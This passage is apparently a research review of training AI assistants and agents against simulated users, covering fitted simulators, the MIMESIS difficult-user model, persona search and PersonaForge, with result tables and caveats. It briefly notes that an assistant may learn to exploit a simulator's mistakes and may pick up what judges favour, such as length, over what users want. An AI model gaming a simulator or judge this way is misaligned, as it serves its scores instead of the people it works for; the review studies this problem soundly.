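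The fitted simulator also learned from people who were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As training changes the assistant, its replies may become unlike any that those people responded to. The simulator may then react unrealistically, and the assistant may learn to exploit its mistakes. Suh and colleagues propose starting simulations partway through real conversations and running them for only a turn or two. But an assistant trained this way might not learn to ask a question whose benefit comes several turns later.

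Some of what the assistant learned may reflect the judges more than the users. Language models used as judges tend to favour long answers, and some participants who wanted something brief found the answers from the assistant trained with the fitted simulator too long. Others described its writing as more personal and natural.

### Teaching a simulator to be difficult

A simulator fitted to conversations reproduces difficult behaviour only as often as it occurs in those conversations. Phan and colleagues set out to train their simulator, MIMESIS, to produce such behaviour directly. They used 2,155 conversations in which people had recorded why they sent their messages and what they thought of the replies. A language model searched these for difficult behaviour, and the researchers reduced the results to 13 habits. The most common, at 41 per cent of instances, was judging an answer by a standard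 the user had never stated. Others included adding requirements late and not answering the assistant's questions.

The researchers gave the searching model 16 categories to start with, and only 0.5 per cent of its findings fell outside them. The list of habits therefore depends a good deal on what the designers expected, as does the list of kitchen events in hidden-utility self-play. The researchers then rewarded MIMESIS for showing an assigned habit at a suitable moment, staying natural and keeping to the facts of the case. In a third of these training conversations, it had no assigned habit.

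Phan and colleagues trained an agent with 8 billion parameters in five environments, once with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user and once with MIMESIS. They tested it in those five environments and three new ones, using nine user models that neither version had trained with. The agent averaged 18.5 before training, 26.1 after training with GPT-5.5 and 29.5 after training with MIMESIS. The version trained with MIMESIS scored highest with all nine user models. All nine were language models, so the study does not show that the agent works better with people.

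Scores differ greatly between environments, which the average doesn't show. The table gives scores averaged over the test users. The persuasion row leaves out Claude Opus 5, which refused to play the user in that environment.

| Environment | Untrained | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunctionGym | 1.0 | 6.3 | 20.5 |
| Customer service, based on τ-bench | 2.4 | 14.1 | 15.6 |
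| Persuasion | 44.0 | 34.6 | 43.7 |

In customer service, the choice of simulator made little difference. In persuasion, practice with GPT-5.5 made the agent worse at persuading other users, even though persuasion was one of the training environments. The agent may have learned arguments that work on GPT-5.5 but on few others. Practice with MIMESIS made the agent neither worse nor better.

A simulator built to be difficult can be more difficult than a real person. In one shop task, the customer is a private person who shares information only when necessary. The human participant playing this role asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, then gave them. GPT-5.5 gave its details straight away, while the larger version of MIMESIS kept refusing to identify itself and finally asked for a transfer. An agent that trained with many customers like this last one might learn to expect a refusal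 from anyone who asks why it needs their details.

Phan and colleagues also used the private thoughts that MIMESIS writes before each message. After a conversation, a coaching model reads these thoughts and the user's next message, and writes a note on how the agent could have replied better. A copy of the agent rereads the original reply with the note in view, and training gives each word the weight

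weight = 1 / (1 + (p / q)⁵)

where q is the word's probability with the note and p its probability without it. A word that the note makes twice as likely gets a weight of 0.97, and one that it makes half as likely gets 0.03. This raised the average score from 29.5 to 31.1. The agent learns in this way to anticipate unspoken wishes, but they are wishes that a simulator made up.

### Less cooperative personas, tested with people

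In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026) searched for better instructions for the simulator without changing its weights. A language model repeatedly rewrote a program that generates personas, and the search kept the versions that scored well on two measures. One was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the resulting conversations came from people. The other was coverage, which compares personas with real users on 19 features, such as message length and how often the user pushes back. Coverage improves when every real user has a similar persona and every persona has a similar real user.

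The search produced characters such as a distracted commuter and a forgetful older person, whose instructions included answering only one of the agent's questions at a time. In a blind test, 16 people judged the simulated customers to be human 80.4 per cent of the time, compared with 80.0 per cent for real customers and 46.5 per cent for the usual simulator. The search reached similar scores when it started from wholly polite and patient personas, so the difficult behaviour does not seem to depend on which personas the designers started with.

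The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of an agent with 31 billion parameters on the same amount of customer-service data. One copy learned from conversations with the usual simulator, and the other from a mixture that included the new personas. Thirty-six people held 239 chats with the two agents.

| | Usual simulator only | With the new personas |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 29.5% | 36.4% |
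| Chats with unwanted actions | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| Turns per chat | 13.5 | 15.2 |

This evidence comes from people, but it is weaker than the evidence from Suh and colleagues. If the chats were split evenly, the difference in completed tasks is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 6 points. The difference in unwanted actions is nearly twice its standard error. When Chopra and colleagues compared the agents task by task, the odds of success were about twice as high for the agent trained with the new personas. The study did not include an untrained agent, so it cannot show whether either kind of training helped.

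The participants also received guidance from a language model, which followed each chat and showed them cards suggesting what to do next and how to behave, though they could ignore these. The training data contained only successful conversations, so personas that usually caused the agent to fail would have contributed little.

### Personas built from real requests

In *PersonaForge*, Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first examined how people use agents at work. In 16,000 real sessions, about three-quarters had more than one user message, and users corrected the agent in 38.7 per cent of those multi-message sessions. To simulate such users, PersonaForge takes a real opening request and has a language model infer a person who might have sent it. It gives that person an occupation, a personality type, a level of technical skill, an area of knowledge and memories to reveal gradually.

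Some rules deliberately remove unusual people. PersonaForge never pairs a non-technical user with a highly technical occupation, although the manager of a software team may well be non-technical. It also flags any user message of more than 1,500 characters as a sign that the simulator has started doing the agent's job, unless the message looks like pasted code. In real conversations, 0.8 per cent of follow-up messages are at least that long.

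Fine-tuning on 6,300 of these conversations raised one model's score from 76.2 to 80.3 per cent and another's from 60.4 to 76.1. Claude Opus 4.6 played the user in these tests and another language model did the scoring, so these gains were measured only with a simulated user. The test tasks also require the user to reveal information gradually, as the training personas do. On tasks from another benchmark, the two models gained 1.4 and 10.1 points.

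Lv and colleagues also trained the first model on replayed conversations with real users, and it scored 75.6 per cent, slightly below the untrained model. They attribute this to the recorded users' inability to respond to what the agent does. The result raises the Overcooked dispute over human data again, and it appears to conflict with another experiment, in which Suh and colleagues trained an assistant on real conversations without a simulator. They stopped each conversation at a user's message, had the assistant write the next reply and rewarded only that reply. On WildBench, this assistant met 61.0 per cent of the requirements, almost the same as the one trained with the fitted simulator.

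The methods differ enough to explain the conflict. Suh and colleagues' assistant wrote its own replies and learned from their scores, whereas Lv and colleagues' model learned to imitate recorded replies. WildBench also tests single replies to real conversations, the same task Suh and colleagues' assistant was trained on. In full conversations with simulators, that assistant scored 0.9 to 2.2 points lower than the one trained with the fitted simulator.

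### Better habits or better inference

An assistant can please more people on average without learning anything about the person it is talking to, as the robot that always fetches dishes does. The near-tie on WildBench suggests that the fitted simulator helps more by exposing the assistant to real users' messages than by giving it practice in responding to their reactions. But even an assistant that writes only one reply can learn to read clues in a user's earlier messages.

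The most direct evidence about the prior comes from the first turn, when the assistant has seen only an opening request. People tended to prefer the assistant trained with the fitted simulator even then, although the figures for single turns are uncertain. Its first reply may have reflected better assumptions about what people want, or it may have been better written.

Its lead tended to grow in later turns, as it also did in tests with the fitted simulator. Adaptation could explain this pattern, but Suh and colleagues favour the explanation that the other assistant drifts into conversations unlike any in its training and does progressively worse. The human study cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Each conversation continued from whichever reply the participant preferred, so both assistants were answering a history they had partly written together.

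A more direct test would compare people who open with the same request but want different things, such as a short answer and a detailed one. If the assistant infers what each person wants, its replies to them should diverge as the conversations go on and become similar again when the tester deletes the earlier messages. The main results of all four studies are averages over users, so an assistant could make any of these gains while serving some people worse, including the AAVE speakers with whom GPT-4o already succeeded less often.
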